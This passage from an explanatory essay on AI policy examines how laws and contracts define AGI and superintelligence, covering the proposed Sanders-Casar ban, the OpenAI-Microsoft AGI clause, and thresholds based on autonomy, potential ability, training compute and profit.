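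Some people who want regulation oppose the bill for other reasons. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports creating an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department to seek such an agreement. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a UK bill also seeks a ban. Even if both bills became law, developers in other countries could continue.

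### AGI as a term in a contract

Large payments and rights in the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft once depended on a definition of AGI. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

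The phrase "highly autonomous systems" in OpenAI's charter was a poor basis for settling such a dispute. The companies reportedly agreed on a financial test as well. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* puts it at $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI, but METR's *AGI*, a short guide to definitions, puts it at $100 billion in profits. The difference matters because a company can take in $100 billion and spend it all on computing power. A test based on profit also depends on prices, wages and competition. If a rival offered an equally good system for half the price, OpenAI's profits might never reach $100 billion, however capable its own system was.

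In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel had verified one. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and would include models developed after AGI. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress its technology made. When the payments end therefore no longer depends on whether a system counts as AGI. It depends on a date and a sum of money, which are much easier to check.

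### Thresholds that a setting can move

A threshold that requires autonomy is easy to avoid if "autonomous" means allowed to act alone. Suppose a law applies only to highly autonomous systems, and a company has a system that outperforms experts at every kind of office work. The company could avoid the law by hiring a clerk to approve each action. A clerk who approved 500 actions an hour would have about seven seconds for each, too little to understand most of them. The system would be autonomous in practice, but the law would not apply to it. A contract can create the opposite incentive, because a company that would gain from reaching AGI could remove an approval rule that it ought to keep.

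Legislators can avoid this by referring to what a system could do without supervision. S. 2938, a bill from September 2025 (text on Congress.wiki), would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. According to a summary by Congress Docket, its definition of superintelligence includes "enabling long-term autonomous operation". The word "enabling" suggests that the system's ability matters, in which case hiring a clerk wouldn't take the system outside the definition. A court might disagree if it focused on how the company operated the system.

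*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that sponsors Sanders and Casar published before the full bill, went further. It defines superintelligence to include a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed people's across a broad range of domains. An approval rule would make no difference under this wording. But the wording could also cover systems whose makers have deliberately restrained them. If Bengio's Scientist AI worked as he hopes, it might match people at a broad range of intellectual tasks. The ban would then apply even though the system had no goals and its developer had left out agency to make it safer.

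A law that treats restrained and unrestrained systems alike may be fair when the restraint is easy to remove, as it would be with Scientist AI, but it gives companies less reason to develop restraints that last.

The main kinds of threshold react differently to an approval rule, and each makes a typical mistake.

| What the threshold measures | Example | Effect of an approval rule | Typical mistake |
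|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | "Highly autonomous", meaning allowed to act alone | Takes the system below the threshold | Misses a capable system that only a setting holds back |
| Potential ability | "Can easily be modified to exhibit" | None | Treats a well-restrained system like an unrestrained one |
| Computation used in training | 10²⁵ operations | None | Misses abilities that come from better methods or tools |
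| Money | $100 billion in profits | May delay it by raising costs | Misses a system that nobody sells |

Computation is the easiest criterion to measure before a system exists, so it suits a rule about when a company must ask permission to start building one. But it is a rough guide to ability, and legislators disagree about where to set the limit. S. 2938 sets it for an "advanced" system at more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders and Casar bill.

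A rule about potential ability is hard to write mainly because "easily" is hard to define. A regulator could define it by cost, for example by counting an ability as present if a skilled team could restore it for less than $2 million. Under this test, a model restrained only by an approval rule would clearly still count as having the ability, and so would most models trained to refuse requests. A model trained on filtered data might not, for some subjects, if the missing material was expensive enough to replace.

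The result would soon change. If restoring an ability costs $10 million today and the cost halves every year, it will be $1.25 million in three years. A model that was legal when its developer published the weights would then cross the legal threshold without anyone having changed it, and nobody could recall the copies. The regulator would have to estimate future costs before release, which again requires forecasting what will become feasible.
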